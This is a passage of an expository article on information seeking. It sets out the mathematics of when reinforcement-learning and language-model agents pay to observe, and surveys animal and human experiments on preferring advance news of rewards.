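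The clearest change in behaviour came in a simple chain of eleven states, where each measurement subtracted 0.05 from the reward and reaching the goal added 1. Within 30 episodes the agent had stopped measuring and relied on its own estimates. The chain was deterministic, so once the agent knew where each action led, it had nothing new to learn from measuring. On slippery ice, measuring could still be worthwhile in every episode, because slips are random and the agent cannot learn to predict them.

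The agent didn't discover measuring by itself, however, because Bellinger and colleagues started the learned values of measuring slightly above zero, typically at 0.1, and the values of not measuring at zero. The agent therefore began by measuring and later learned to stop. In a chain with random moves, an agent with a starting value too close to zero relied on its model before the model was accurate, lost track of its position, and needed more steps and more measurements. On the slippery lake, the researchers had to raise the starting value to 10, ten times the reward for reaching the goal.

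### Why an agent may never learn to look

The starting values avoid a circular problem. Looking brings no reward until the agent can use what it sees, which it can only learn to do by looking.

Case A makes this precise. Suppose the lamp is always right, the policy lights it with probability $p$, and after lighting it the policy opens the indicated box with probability $u$. Without the lamp it gets 5 on average, so its expected reward is

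$$J = 5(1-p) + p\,(10u - c).$$

Training changes the policy in the direction that raises $J$. The two slopes are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = 10u - 5 - c, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial u} = 10p.$$

An untrained policy ignores what the lamp shows, so $u = 0.5$ and the first slope is $-c$. Training therefore makes the policy light the lamp less often at first. With $c = 2$, this changes only after $u$ rises above 0.7. The second slope, which moves the policy towards using the lamp properly, is proportional to $p$. It is 5 for a policy that lights the lamp in half of its episodes, but only 0.1 for one that lights it once in a hundred.

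The policy still learns something from rare looks, but if it seldom looks at the outset, training may well end before it has learned that the lamp is useful. A larger penalty for looking makes this more likely, because it discourages looking more strongly and because the policy has to follow the lamp more reliably before the benefit of looking exceeds the penalty.

How the agent explores early in training matters because it has to discover both the signal and the right response to it, and neither helps without the other. Bellinger and colleagues got their agent to look by starting it with inflated value estimates. Wang and colleagues used a term that favours random choices and reduced it to zero over training, which would have led the network to pull the eleventh arm many times before it had learned what the payouts indicated. A trainer could also leave the lamp on without deducting reward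 until the policy follows it, and only then start the deductions.

The agent must also still have the reading when it makes the later choice, either because the reading stays in view or because the policy stores it. A policy without memory that saw the lamp for an instant and then had to choose would be left with $u = 0.5$ however it was trained, so the best it could learn is not to look.

The agent also needs enough later choices to make up for the reward it gives up to get the signal. If Wang and colleagues' episodes had lasted for one pull, choosing the eleventh arm would have lost the agent 0.85. With two pulls, starting with that arm averages 5.55, against 3.2 for searching among the ordinary arms. A weaker signal requires more later choices, or choices with more at stake. Finally, the signal has to keep providing information the agent couldn't work out for itself. If the prize were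 always in the left box, an agent would soon learn to open that box and leave the lamp off.

### Do language-model agents buy information when it is worth the price?

Language models have an advantage over these agents, because people can tell them in words what a signal means. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) includes a bandit much like Wang and colleagues', in which one arm's payout reveals the number of the best arm. The prompt explains this rule, so the model doesn't have to discover it by trial and error, but it still has to judge whether the information is worth the reward it gives up to get it.

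Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open language model. In their simplest task, one of three boxes holds a prize worth 1. The model can make its final choice of box immediately or first check whether a box holds the prize, and each check multiplies the final reward by a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If there were only two equally likely boxes, one check would reveal where the prize is and guarantee a reward of $\gamma$. Guessing would earn an average of 0.5, so checking would be worthwhile if $\gamma$ were above 0.5.

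When the prompt gave the probability for each box, the model's choices matched the reference policy in 94 of 100 problems, and its average reward was 0.625 against the reference policy's 0.649. Without those probabilities, it matched in only 23 and averaged 0.476. Part of this gap reflects missing information rather than poor judgement, since the reference policy still knew the probabilities. With its step-by-step reasoning turned off, the model matched in only 20 problems even when the prompt included the probabilities.

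The reference policy doesn't seem exactly optimal. It opens a box only if the box's probability exceeds $\gamma$, and otherwise checks the most likely one. But if the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, opening the most likely box immediately gives an average reward of 0.4, while checking first gives at most 0.35. The match rates therefore measure agreement with a sensible rule, so the average rewards are the safer comparison.

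In a more realistic task, the model answered factual questions and could look up a passage first, but doing so reduced its reward by an amount that varied from question to question. It was right 22.6% of the time if it never looked anything up and 57.8% if it always did, so on average a lookup is worthwhile only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.39. With reasoning turned off, the model looked things up for 97.7% of questions, almost regardless of the reduction. With reasoning on, it did so for 61.4% and earned more reward (0.283 against 0.244), but still responded only weakly to the size of the reduction. Its main problem seems to have been that it misjudged how likely it was to be right. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy was 0.618, which a simple statistical correction reduced to 0.029. Giving the model the corrected estimates raised its reward slightly, to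 0.293.

Ding and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the model to read data files whose format it couldn't see. The model could test one feature of the format, such as which character separates the columns, or write code based on a guess and see whether it ran. Each option carried a penalty, and which penalty was larger varied. Training raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.259 and reduced the number of tests from 2.67 to 2.13 per task. But the trained model always ran a test before its first attempt at code, a habit that worked well on average but didn't change when the penalty for code was small. When the model also received estimated probabilities for each format during training, it adapted to the penalties, and its reward rose to 0.268.

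Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on thousands of simulated business problems, such as ordering stock or planning delivery routes. Key numbers, such as the demand for each product, stay hidden until the model uses one of its limited turns to request them. A score of 1 means the model did as well as the best plan made with full information. In most of the problems, a score of 0 means it did as well as a fixed policy that never requests anything.

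The average score across five kinds of problem, three of which weren't in the training, rose from 0.204 to 0.815. Most of the improvement seems to come from learning to plan over many steps with facts the model could already get, rather than from better information-seeking. In a version that revealed all the numbers at the start, the untrained model scored only 0.231, so having to find them lowered its score by just 0.027. After training, the model scored 0.875 with the numbers revealed and 0.815 without.

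The purest test of buying information in this work is a search among several options, where the model pays for each inspection and then claims one option. The training didn't include this kind of problem, and the score rose only from 0.310 to 0.376 after it. The scale is harsh, since a score of 1 requires picking the best option on the first inspection, which takes luck, but the gain was still the smallest of the eleven kinds of problem. In one example, both versions of the model identified the same leading option, but only the trained one stopped inspecting before the costs outweighed the benefit.

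In other tests, too, language models have trouble using information they already have. In *AlgoWorlds* (2026), agents could call information-providing tools up to 255 times before making a final decision. They generally gathered enough to determine the best decision, but no agent found it in more than 40% of tasks. In *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026), where tools had a price, a language model that managed its own purchases bought too few, and its average payoffs in two settings were 0.024 and −0.121. A separate stopping rule that used the same scores for the tools got 0.400 and 0.331. The same kind of model can buy too much or too little information, depending on the task and on whether it reasons about the price, so together the results don't suggest a general preference for information.

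A test of whether an agent seeks useful information or just any information should include some facts that aren't useful. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) does this in a benchmark where the agent can question a human operator before submitting a plan. The benchmark values each hidden fact by how much worse the agent's plan would be without it. In one task, the agent has to choose a blend of ingredients, and two hidden prices lower the best possible profit. One of them, the price of glucose syrup, doesn't change which blend is best, so the benchmark values that fact at zero.

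## Animals and people that pay for news of a reward they cannot change

Monkeys, rats, mice, pigeons, starlings and people all choose to learn about their rewards even when the information can't change any later choice, and they sometimes give up a lot to get it.

### From Wyckoff's pedal to the modern task

The American psychologist L. Benjamin Wyckoff described this behaviour in pigeons in 1952. His birds pecked at a key that delivered food in some periods and never in others, and normally nothing showed which kind of period it was. Stepping on a pedal turned the key one colour if food was available and another if it wasn't. The pedal had no effect on the food, but the pigeons stepped on it more when the colours matched the periods than when the colours were random. Wyckoff called stepping on the pedal an observing response. The information had some use, since a pigeon that knew no food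 was coming could peck less.

In later experiments, the animal makes a choice and then can only wait. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka showed two monkeys a pair of coloured targets on a screen, and each monkey chose one by looking at it. A shape then appeared for 2.25 seconds, followed by either a large drink of water (about 1 ml) or a tiny one (0.04 ml). The two drinks were equally likely whichever target the monkey chose. After one colour, the shape was a cross if the large drink was coming and a wave pattern if the small one was. After the other colour, the same two shapes appeared at random. On some trials only one target appeared, which kept the monkeys familiar with both.

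Within a few days, one monkey was choosing the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other nearly always. They might have used the information to prepare for the water, for example by tensing their cheeks to enjoy it more. The researchers therefore ran a second version in which another shape, shown for the last 1.5 seconds of every trial, always revealed the size of the drink. The monkeys could prepare equally well after either choice, but they still chose to find out early. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two colours, the monkeys switched to the newly informative one.

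*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* (Iigaya, Story and colleagues, 2016) describes a follow-up experiment in which monkeys chose among three targets. One always led to an informative shape, one did so half the time and one never did. The monkeys strongly preferred the first to the second and the second to the third.

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also recorded 47 neurons that they took to be dopamine neurons. Such cells fire in a burst when an animal's prospects turn out better than expected and pause briefly when they turn out worse. The recorded neurons also fired in a burst when the informative target appeared alone, and their firing dipped when the random target appeared alone. The difference was greater in the monkey with the stronger preference for information, and in the other monkey it was greater on days when that animal chose information more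 often. But the researchers recorded from only two monkeys and selected neurons that responded to water. They say the results do not settle why information has this value.

### How much monkeys and birds give up

If the two options offer the same reward, even a slight preference can decide every choice. Blanchard and colleagues got their figure of up to 25 percent by varying the amount of water at stake, which the monkeys could see as the height of a coloured column. According to the University of Rochester, the monkeys were more curious about gambles with larger stakes. Their choices combined the value of the water with the value of the information, but neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in evaluating options, encoded the two separately and had no systematic tendency to combine them.

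Birds can give up far more. In 2010, Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall gave pigeons a choice between two options. The first led to food 20% of the time, and a colour immediately showed whether food was coming. The second led to food 50% of the time, but its colours carried no information. The pigeons preferred the first option and so lost 60% of the food they could have had. *Do goldfish like to be informed?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) cites a more extreme result with starlings. They preferred a signalled 5% chance of food to an unsignalled 50% chance, and so lost 90% of the food they could have had, although the signal came only ten seconds before the outcome.

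Ajuwon and colleagues note in their 2024 review that rats also like to know in advance but, unlike pigeons and starlings, drop this preference when it would lose them a lot of reward. The amounts that animals sacrifice are hard to compare across species because the monkeys accepted smaller drinks, whereas the birds accepted food less often, which also changes how often the news is good.

### People who pay with money or pain

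Experimenters can tell people that the information is useless. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) ran a lottery in which each trial paid 20 cents or nothing, with equal chance. While waiting for the result, participants watched five cards turn over, one every three seconds. They could choose a set in which mostly black cards meant a win and mostly red cards meant a loss, or a set whose colours were unrelated to the result. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the experimenters deducted only from a win.

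The 40 participants in the first experiment chose the informative set in 44% of trials, and in clearly more than half when it was free. They chose it less often as the price rose, but some still chose it at 5 cents, a quarter of the prize. On average they gave up 2.9% of their available winnings, compared with about 11% for somebody who bought the information every time, if the four prices came up equally often.

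Bennett and colleagues tested whether people chose the informative set on more than 0% of the paid trials, a result that occasional mistakes could also produce. Better evidence is that a model in which people also disliked lasting uncertainty fitted the choices of 37 of the 40 people better than one in which they cared only about money. It was still better overall without the free trials. The preference was also stable over seven blocks of trials, so people weren't just trying out a new option. In a second experiment, 40 other people bought the information slightly more often when the cards turned over faster.

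A few cents may be too little to matter to anyone. *When knowledge hurts* (Bode, Sun and colleagues, 2023) instead tested whether people would accept heat on the forearm in exchange for information. The researchers set the temperatures individually for 40 participants, with averages of 38.3°C for low pain, 42.0°C for moderate pain and 45.8°C for high pain. In each trial, a coin with a red side and a blue side decided how many points the participant won. The participant knew the two possible amounts, but had to accept the heat to learn which colour stood for which amount. Refusing didn't shorten the trial, and the points counted either way.

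People accepted even high pain in nearly half of the trials. They were more willing when the average prize was larger and, separately, when the two prizes were further apart. In this experiment, unlike the others, participants who refused the heat never learned what they had won on that trial, though they saw which colour won. So they were accepting pain to find out at all, which may be worth more to people than finding out early.

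### Is reducing uncertainty rewarding?

Two explanations date from the 1950s, and Bromberg-Martin and Monosov (2020), in *Neural circuitry of information seeking*, trace how several fields arrived at versions of both. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that information is valuable because it reduces uncertainty. He suggested measuring uncertainty with a formula from information theory, which was then new. If the probability of reward is $p$, the uncertainty in bits is

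$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This gives 1 bit for an even chance, 0.72 for a 20% chance, 0.29 for a 5% chance and zero when the outcome is certain.

The best support for this explanation comes from monkeys. Bromberg-Martin and Monosov describe a network of brain areas, including the anterior cingulate cortex and parts of the basal ganglia, in which some neurons become active when a monkey is uncertain about a reward. Their activity rises until the information is due, and is much weaker if the reward is certain or no information is coming. When researchers inactivated the parts of the basal ganglia that contain these neurons, the monkeys were worse at shifting their gaze to informative cues. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, and it suggests that monkeys have a mechanism for seeking information that is partly separate from the one for seeking water.

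Pigeons fit this explanation badly. Learning that no food is coming removes as much uncertainty as learning that it is, but in several experiments reviewed by Ajuwon and colleagues, pigeons would not work for a cue that appeared only when no food was coming. One study also found that pigeons want information more when the outcome is less certain, but another did not.

Stakes are a problem for Berlyne's formula as well. Every coin flip in the pain experiment had two equally likely results, so the uncertainty was always 1 bit, but people accepted more pain when the prizes were further apart. Measuring uncertainty by how much the possible rewards differ would account for this, but not for the separate effect of a larger average prize.

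The two versions of this explanation differ in how well they account for the starlings' choice. If birds enjoy resolving uncertainty, a 5% chance of food gives them little to enjoy, since they can already be nearly sure of getting nothing. If they dislike waiting in uncertainty, avoiding the unsignalled 50% option makes more sense, because it is the worst possible one. Bennett and colleagues' model uses the second version.

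### Good news as a reward in itself

Wyckoff's own explanation relied on learned association and did not require animals to care about uncertainty. A cue regularly followed by food becomes attractive, and psychologists call it a conditioned reinforcer. A cue followed by no food should become unattractive. If the good cue attracts the animal more than the bad cue repels it, the animal will prefer the informative option.

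Let $v(x)$ be the attractiveness of a cue after which food comes with probability $x$. An option that gives food with probability $p$, and whose cues reveal beforehand whether food will come, has an average attractiveness of $p\,v(1) + (1-p)\,v(0)$. An unsignalled option that gives food with probability $q$ has an attractiveness of $v(q)$. If $v(x) = x$, signalling makes no difference. Wyckoff and, later, some economists suggested $v(x) = x^2$. If both options give food half the time, the signalled one then scores 0.5 and the unsignalled one 0.25, which matches the monkeys' preference for the signalled option.

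Squaring the probability of food doesn't explain the birds' choices. Stagner and Zentall's signalled option would be worth 0.2 and the unsignalled one 0.25, so the pigeons should have chosen the unsignalled one. Cubing the probability would explain the pigeons' choice (0.2 against 0.125), but the starlings' choice requires roughly a fifth power. A cue followed by food half the time would then have to be less than a twentieth as attractive as one always followed by food. This is unlikely to be the full explanation for the starlings' choice.

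The strongest evidence for this explanation is the pigeons' lack of interest in bad news. The result that fits it least well is Ajuwon and colleagues' report that rats preferred the informative option even when no noticeable cue announced that food was coming. The rats could perhaps have learned that the absence of the bad cue meant food, but an absence seems unlikely to become so attractive. People may also differ from pigeons in their interest in bad news. A 1997 paper on human observing by Lieberman and colleagues is subtitled "bad news is sometimes better than no news".

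The two motives can also work together. In *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement*, Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb (2016) let monkeys search for and look at cues that predicted reward, though looking did not increase the reward. They concluded that both a desire to reduce uncertainty and an attraction to cues that signalled good news influenced where the monkeys looked, with differences between individuals.

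### Goldfish that don't care

If ordinary learning by association is enough to produce the preference, it should appear in most animals that learn this way. The goldfish study tested this on eight fish. Each could swim to either side of a tank, and on both sides food came half the time, after a five-second wait. On one side, a coloured circle immediately showed whether food was coming, while the circles on the other side gave no information. After 15 days of training with one option at a time, each fish made more than 500 choices over 30 days.

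The goldfish showed no preference between the informative side and the other side. They had learned what the circles meant, since they stayed near the feeder when food was certain or possible and swam away when no food was coming. On trials with only one option, they were slower to swim to the informative side. Ajuwon and colleagues conclude that learning by association was not enough to produce the preference for information in goldfish, and suggest that some birds and mammals may have evolved a separate drive to reduce uncertainty.

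That may be right, but another test in the same study weakens the argument. The fish chose directly between circles. They picked the circle for certain food over the one for a 50% chance of food only 46% of the time, which shows no preference, and they picked the circle for no food over the 50% circle only 17% of the time. So the circle for certain food was hardly more attractive than the 50% circle, while the circle for no food was much less attractive. Wyckoff's explanation requires the opposite pattern. Given how these fish seem to have valued the circles, it would predict no preference for the informative side, or even a slight dislike of it, which fits the slower swimming.

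The sample was small, and five seconds may be too short a wait for goldfish, though it is long enough for monkeys. Ajuwon and colleagues also warn against generalising from goldfish to other fish.

### Savouring

Economists have suggested that people enjoy looking forward to good things. Someone who learns on Monday that they have won a holiday can look forward to it all week, more fully than if they were still unsure. Iigaya and colleagues add that surprise increases this pleasure. Good news is more surprising when it is rare, which would help explain why low odds of a reward don't deter animals.

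If the motive is to savour the coming reward, advance news should be more valuable when the wait is longer. Iigaya and colleagues found that people preferred advance news more strongly when the wait for the reward was longer, and Cunningham and Shahan (2019) found that rats will give up food for such news if the delay is long enough. But a longer wait also prolongs the uncertainty, so Berlyne's explanation predicts the same result.

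Experiments with electric shocks distinguish the two explanations better. Bennett and colleagues cite work in which people preferred to learn early rather than late about a shock they couldn't avoid. A shock offers nothing to savour, and knowing that one is coming gives a person longer to dread it. Savouring can account for this preference only if the relief of learning that there will be no shock outweighs the dread. The monkeys' behaviour is also hard to explain by savouring, since they had just over two seconds to look forward to their water.

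### A foraging habit in the laboratory

These explanations concern what drives the animal when it chooses. Vasconcelos and colleagues, who ran the starling experiment, asked instead why such a preference would have evolved. In the wild, a bird that learns its prey will escape can leave and look for other prey. In the laboratory it has to wait either way, but it may still value bad news as if it could leave.

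A rough calculation shows how this could produce the starlings' choice. Suppose the wait is ten seconds and a bird can leave as soon as it gets bad news. With the signalled 5% option, it waits ten seconds in one trial out of twenty, so it averages half a second of waiting and 0.05 food items per trial, or 0.1 items per second of waiting. With the unsignalled 50% option, it always waits ten seconds and averages 0.5 items, or 0.05 per second. By this measure, the signalled option is twice as good. Its rate is 0.1 whatever the chance of food, because the bird waits only when food is certain. This explains the birds' indifference to poor odds better than the other accounts do.

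The calculation leaves out the time spent finding the next opportunity. If the search takes even one second, the signalled option yields about 0.033 items per second and the unsignalled one about 0.045, so the bird should choose the unsignalled option. The explanation therefore works for the 5% case only if starlings largely ignore search time when they compare two options in front of them.

The original model didn't predict that rats would stop choosing the informative option when they had to give up a lot for it. According to Ajuwon and colleagues, later work extended the model to cover differences between species. Goldfish are also puzzling because they swam away after bad news, much as the model's forager would, but showed no preference for getting the news. The goldfish researchers suggest that early information may be less useful to fish that feed by suction and scavenging than to animals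 that pursue prey.

Bromberg-Martin and Monosov propose a broader version of the idea that would also cover people. An animal can rarely work out exactly what a piece of information is worth, especially somewhere unfamiliar. They suggest that the brain moves its estimate towards what similar information is usually worth in nature. Information about an upcoming reward is usually worth something, so the brain values a laboratory cue even when it is worth nothing.

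### When people would rather not know

People sometimes avoid information even when it could be useful to them. Bromberg-Martin and Monosov mention people who avoid medical screening for disease and investors who refuse to check their portfolios when the market is falling, even though a patient could start treatment and an investor could sell.

In a 2018 experiment by Caroline Charpentier, Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Tali Sharot, the same people sometimes paid to learn about a lottery and sometimes paid to stay ignorant. They tended to want to know when the news was likely to be good and not to know when it was likely to be bad. The midbrain, where dopamine neurons are found, also responded more strongly to the prospect of information about likely gains than about likely losses.

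A general dislike of uncertainty can't explain avoiding news, since ignorance prolongs the uncertainty. Savouring and dread explain it more easily, as does a tendency to give good news extra weight. The avoidance also suggests a bias in the experiments with money and pain, because the worst possible news in them was fairly mild. Bennett and colleagues' participants could win 20 cents or nothing, and every coin flip in the pain experiment added points. People might be less eager to buy news about serious losses.

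People also differ a great deal in what leads them to seek information. Bromberg-Martin and Monosov describe a study in which some participants chose information based on uncertainty, some based on the expected reward, and some based on both. In the pain experiment, more anxious participants were somewhat more willing to accept low pain for information (correlations of 0.36 and 0.33 on two measures of anxiety), so anxiety doesn't necessarily make people avoid information. Bode and colleagues found no such relation at moderate or high pain.

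## Whether reinforcement learning produces the same preference in artificial agents

In case B the agent can't change its box, so the only benefit of giving up $c$ for the lamp is finding out early whether it will get 10 or nothing. An ideal agent that wanted only reward would decline. A trained agent's choice depends on how its learning rule treats such a signal and on what else its training contained.

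### Case B under temporal-difference learning

Many agents learn by estimating how much reward will follow each situation. Temporal-difference learning, a standard way to do this, doesn't wait for the end of the episode. It moves each estimate towards the next one:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta, \qquad \delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the estimate for the current situation, $s'$ is the next situation, $r$ is any reward received on the way, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The prediction error $\delta$ is positive when things turn out better than the estimate and negative when they turn out worse. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much each error changes the estimate.

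Suppose the lamp turns green if the agent's box is full and red if it is empty, and take $\gamma = 1$. A reward of 10 always follows green. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a starting estimate of zero, the estimate for green rises to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and eventually to 10. The estimate for red stays at zero. Just before the colour appears, the next estimate is 10 half the time and 0 half the time, and the learner's own estimate stops drifting when the two pulls cancel:

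$$\tfrac12(10 - V) + \tfrac12(0 - V) = 0, \qquad V = 5.$$

The agent gives up $c$ to turn on the lamp, so looking is worth $5 - c$. If it leaves the lamp off, the box delivers 10 or 0 with equal chance, and the same equation gives 5. An agent that has learned correct values therefore won't give up $c$ to look. Discounting doesn't change this, because the box opens at the same time either way.

The same result holds for an agent trained by policy gradient, such as REINFORCE. If it lights the lamp with probability $p$, its expected reward is $5 - pc$, so training lowers $p$ for any positive $c$. In case A the agent could reverse this by learning to follow the lamp, but in case B it has no later choice to improve. *Pavlovian-Instrumental Interaction in 'Observing Behavior'* (Beierholm and Dayan, 2010) likewise argues that standard temporal-difference learning gives no reason to expect the lasting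 preference for the informative target seen in Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka's monkeys.

An agent can still look without preferring to. If $c = 0$, both options are worth 5 and training favours neither, so an agent that always looks at a free lamp may have drifted into doing so. Many agents also choose partly at random, and one that compares 4.9 with 5 may look in nearly half of its episodes. Estimates that haven't settled can also distort how often an agent looks. In Beierholm and Dayan's simulations, an agent that started with low estimates in a task with frequent rewards looked too much at first, and one that started with high estimates in a task with rare rewards looked too little. This is probably because the more common informative cue appears more often than either uninformative cue, so the agent corrects its estimate for that cue sooner.

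As with Wyckoff's cues, a lasting preference requires the two definite signals to be worth more on average than not knowing. Beierholm and Dayan argue that a theory of observing has to explain this.

### Unequal learning from good and bad surprises

One way to upset the averaging is to use a larger learning rate for good surprises than for bad ones. Suppose good surprises count double. With the lamp off, the estimate settles where

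$$\tfrac12 \cdot 2\,(10 - V) = \tfrac12\, V, \qquad V = \tfrac{20}{3} \approx 6.67.$$

The agent overestimates the value of its box, but a perfect lamp doesn't increase the overestimate. The agent values green at exactly 10 and red at exactly 0, because each colour is always followed by the same reward. Its estimate before the colour appears solves the same equation as its estimate without looking. The agent therefore values looking at $6.67 - c$ and not looking at 6.67.

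A lamp that is right 80% of the time is different. After green, the box is full four times in five, so the estimate for green settles where $0.8 \cdot 2\,(10 - V) = 0.2\,V$, which gives 8.89. After red it settles where $0.2 \cdot 2\,(10 - V) = 0.8\,V$, which gives 3.33. Before the colour appears, the two estimates pull with unequal strength:

$$2\,(8.89 - V) = V - 3.33, \qquad V \approx 7.04.$$

So the agent would give up as much as 0.37 for the noisy lamp and nothing for the perfect one. The noisy lamp produces two surprises, one when the colour appears and another when the box opens, and the agent exaggerates the good side of both. With a perfect lamp or no lamp, there is only one surprise.

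If bad surprises count double instead, the agent prefers to leave the noisy lamp off even when $c = 0$. The table gives the estimates after they have settled, before subtracting $c$.

| | Equal learning | Good surprises double | Bad surprises double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp off | 5 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| Perfect lamp | 5 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| 80% lamp, after green | 8 | 8.89 | 6.67 |
| 80% lamp, after red | 2 | 3.33 | 1.11 |
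| 80% lamp, before the colour | 5 | 7.04 | 2.96 |

The last figure in the right-hand column comes from $6.67 - V = 2\,(V - 1.11)$.

A learner that counts good surprises double is a poor model of the monkeys, which preferred targets that gave informative cues more often. The learner values a target the same however often its cues are informative, because an ambiguous cue leaves its estimate unchanged and a definite cue gives the same equation as the perfect lamp. Ordinary temporal-difference learning uses one learning rate for good and bad surprises, so an artificial agent has this bias only if its designers choose a rule that treats them differently.

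### A reward for anticipation

Savouring could also produce the preference, but only under a particular condition. In *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice*, anticipation of a reward $R$ due after a delay $T$ is worth $R\,e^{-\nu(T-t)}$ at time $t$, so it grows as the reward gets closer, at a rate $\nu$. The model adds this up over the wait, with later moments discounted, and combines it with the reward:

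$$Q = V_{\text{reward}} + (\eta_0 + k\,|\delta|)\,V_{\text{anticipation}}.$$

The weight on anticipation has a fixed part, $\eta_0$, and a part that grows with the surprise $\delta$ that the cue caused.

Anticipation alone does not make an agent prefer information. In case B, an agent anticipates a reward of 10 if it sees green, 0 if it sees red, and 5 if it is uninformed. Average anticipation is therefore 5 with or without the information, as is the average reward. Simulations by Iigaya and colleagues without the surprise term likewise showed no preference between the monkeys' targets.

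Surprise breaks the tie between looking and not looking. Green signals a reward of 10, which is 5 above the average, so the surprise adds $5k$ to the weight on anticipating that reward. Red is equally surprising, but there is no reward to anticipate. An agent that doesn't look gets no surprise until the box opens, when the wait is over. If $A$ is the anticipation that one unit of reward provides over the wait, and green appears half the time, looking is worth about $\tfrac12 \times 5k \times 10A = 25kA$ more than not looking. (This leaves out the further surprise that anticipation itself adds to the cue.) An informative cue that comes only half the time gives half this advantage, which matches the order of the monkeys' preferences.

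To best fit people's choices, the model also had to give a negative value to getting no reward. This surprised Iigaya and colleagues, who used pictures as rewards and found that the negative value of no picture was almost as large as the positive value of a picture. Participants seem to have dreaded getting no picture as well as savoured getting one, and surprise magnified both. In the model, dread works on a shorter timescale than savouring, so it cancels savouring when the wait is short and fades when the wait is long. This matched participants' choices, as they were indifferent to advance news at delays of ten seconds or less and preferred it at 20 and 40 seconds.

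In the first experiment, the full model scored 2583 on a measure of fit where lower is better. An ordinary learner without anticipation or discounting scored 2598, and a model with anticipation but no boost from surprise scored 2659. The data are therefore strong evidence against anticipation without the boost, but the full model's advantage over the ordinary learner is much smaller.

An ordinary training program rewards an agent for events in the environment, not for anticipating them. Rewarding the agent at every waiting step in proportion to its own estimate of the coming reward would not make it give up anything for the lamp, for the same reason that unboosted anticipation doesn't. To do that, the extra reward would have to rise more than proportionally with the estimate.

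### Losing track of an uncertain reward

Beierholm and Dayan explain the monkeys' behaviour without assigning any value to information or waiting. Their explanation relies on Pavlovian responses, which are automatic reactions to a prediction of reward or punishment, whether or not the reaction helps. For example, an animal may approach an object that predicts food even if approaching it makes the food go away. In the monkeys' case the response is internal, and the animal stays engaged with the task when its prospects are good and sometimes disengages when they are poor.

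The model is a standard temporal-difference learner, except that it has to keep its current situation in working memory between the cue and the water. Each second it may fail to do so, and failure is more likely when the predicted reward is lower. After a lapse, it moves to a fixed low-value state and stays there until the water arrives.

In case B, suppose that the agent never lapses after green, lapses a tenth of the time with the lamp off, and lapses often after red, and that it values the lapsed state at zero. Green is still worth 10, and red is still worth 0 because there was nothing to lose. But the estimate with the lamp off is now $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 0 = 4.5$. Looking is worth $5 - c$, so the agent would give up as much as 0.5 to look, although lapses don't change the reward it actually gets. The preference comes entirely from undervaluing the uncertain option, not from a pull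 towards the good cue.

The simulated choices were similar to those of the two monkeys, and a single setting, how strictly the agent picks the more valuable option, accounted for the difference between the monkeys. After the colours swapped meaning, the monkeys took 1,200 to 2,400 choice trials to change their choices, and the model reproduced this slowness. Beierholm and Dayan take it as a hint that the information itself was worth very little.

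The effect is small by design, and the monkeys in that experiment didn't have to give anything up. Beierholm and Dayan say that their model could not produce preferences as strong as those of some pigeons, which chose an option that gave signalled food half the time over one that always gave food. Iigaya and colleagues add that the account is not supported by recordings from the lateral habenula, where neurons respond to prediction errors in the opposite direction to dopamine neurons. If complete lapses do occur, dopamine responses to a large drink after an uninformative cue should fall into two groups, one about twice as strong as the other. This prediction has not been tested and could help settle the question.

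Artificial agents with memory can lose track too, but an ordinary recurrent network has no built-in link between how well it remembers and how much reward it predicts. It could still undervalue an uncertain state because it uses the same parameters for every situation. If an unlit lamp resembles a red one in the network's inputs, learning that red means no reward may also lower its estimate for the unlit lamp. Further training should correct this if the network can distinguish the two, but an agent tested early might appear to prefer information.

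### Bonuses for information

Designers sometimes add the preference on purpose. An agent that gets reward only at the end of a long task has little to learn from, and a bonus for information gives it a reason to explore. Suppose the bonus is $b$ for each bit of uncertainty that the lamp removes. A perfect lamp removes 1 bit in case B, so the agent gives up $c$ to use it if $c < b$. The 80% lamp leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so its bonus is only $0.28b$.

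The form of the bonus matters a great deal here, because the agent will find out what is in the box anyway. *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards* (Satsangi, Lim and colleagues, 2020) describes two common forms. One rewards each reduction in uncertainty. If this includes what the agent learns when the box opens, the agent receives $b$ with or without the lamp, so the lamp adds value only if the agent discounts later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a wait of ten steps, the late bonus shrinks to $0.35b$, so learning early is worth $0.65b$ more. The other form penalizes the agent for its remaining uncertainty at every step. Ten steps without the lamp then add up to a penalty of $10b$ before discounting, so this agent will give up more reward to look when the wait is longer, much as people do.

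Computing these bonuses requires the agent's exact probabilities, which often take too much computation to work out. Satsangi and colleagues prove that a simpler reward, 1 for correctly guessing the hidden fact and 0 for a wrong guess, comes close. With $n$ possible answers, and after a constant shift, the two differ by at most $\ln(e + n - 1) - 1$, or about 0.31 for two boxes. They used this simpler reward to train one network to choose sensors and another to predict from them, for instance to track people in a shopping mall.

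In case B, this simpler reward gives the agent a new decision, which is to guess whether its box is full before the box opens. The lamp raises its chance of being right from one half to one, so the news is now instrumental and adds 0.5 to its expected reward for each guess. The approximation also ignores information that doesn't change the guess. If the agent is already 80% sure that its box is full, a lamp that is right 70% of the time never changes the guess, so a guessing reward gives the agent nothing extra for seeing it. An uncertainty bonus does reward the agent, because the lamp removes about 0.08 bits of uncertainty on average.

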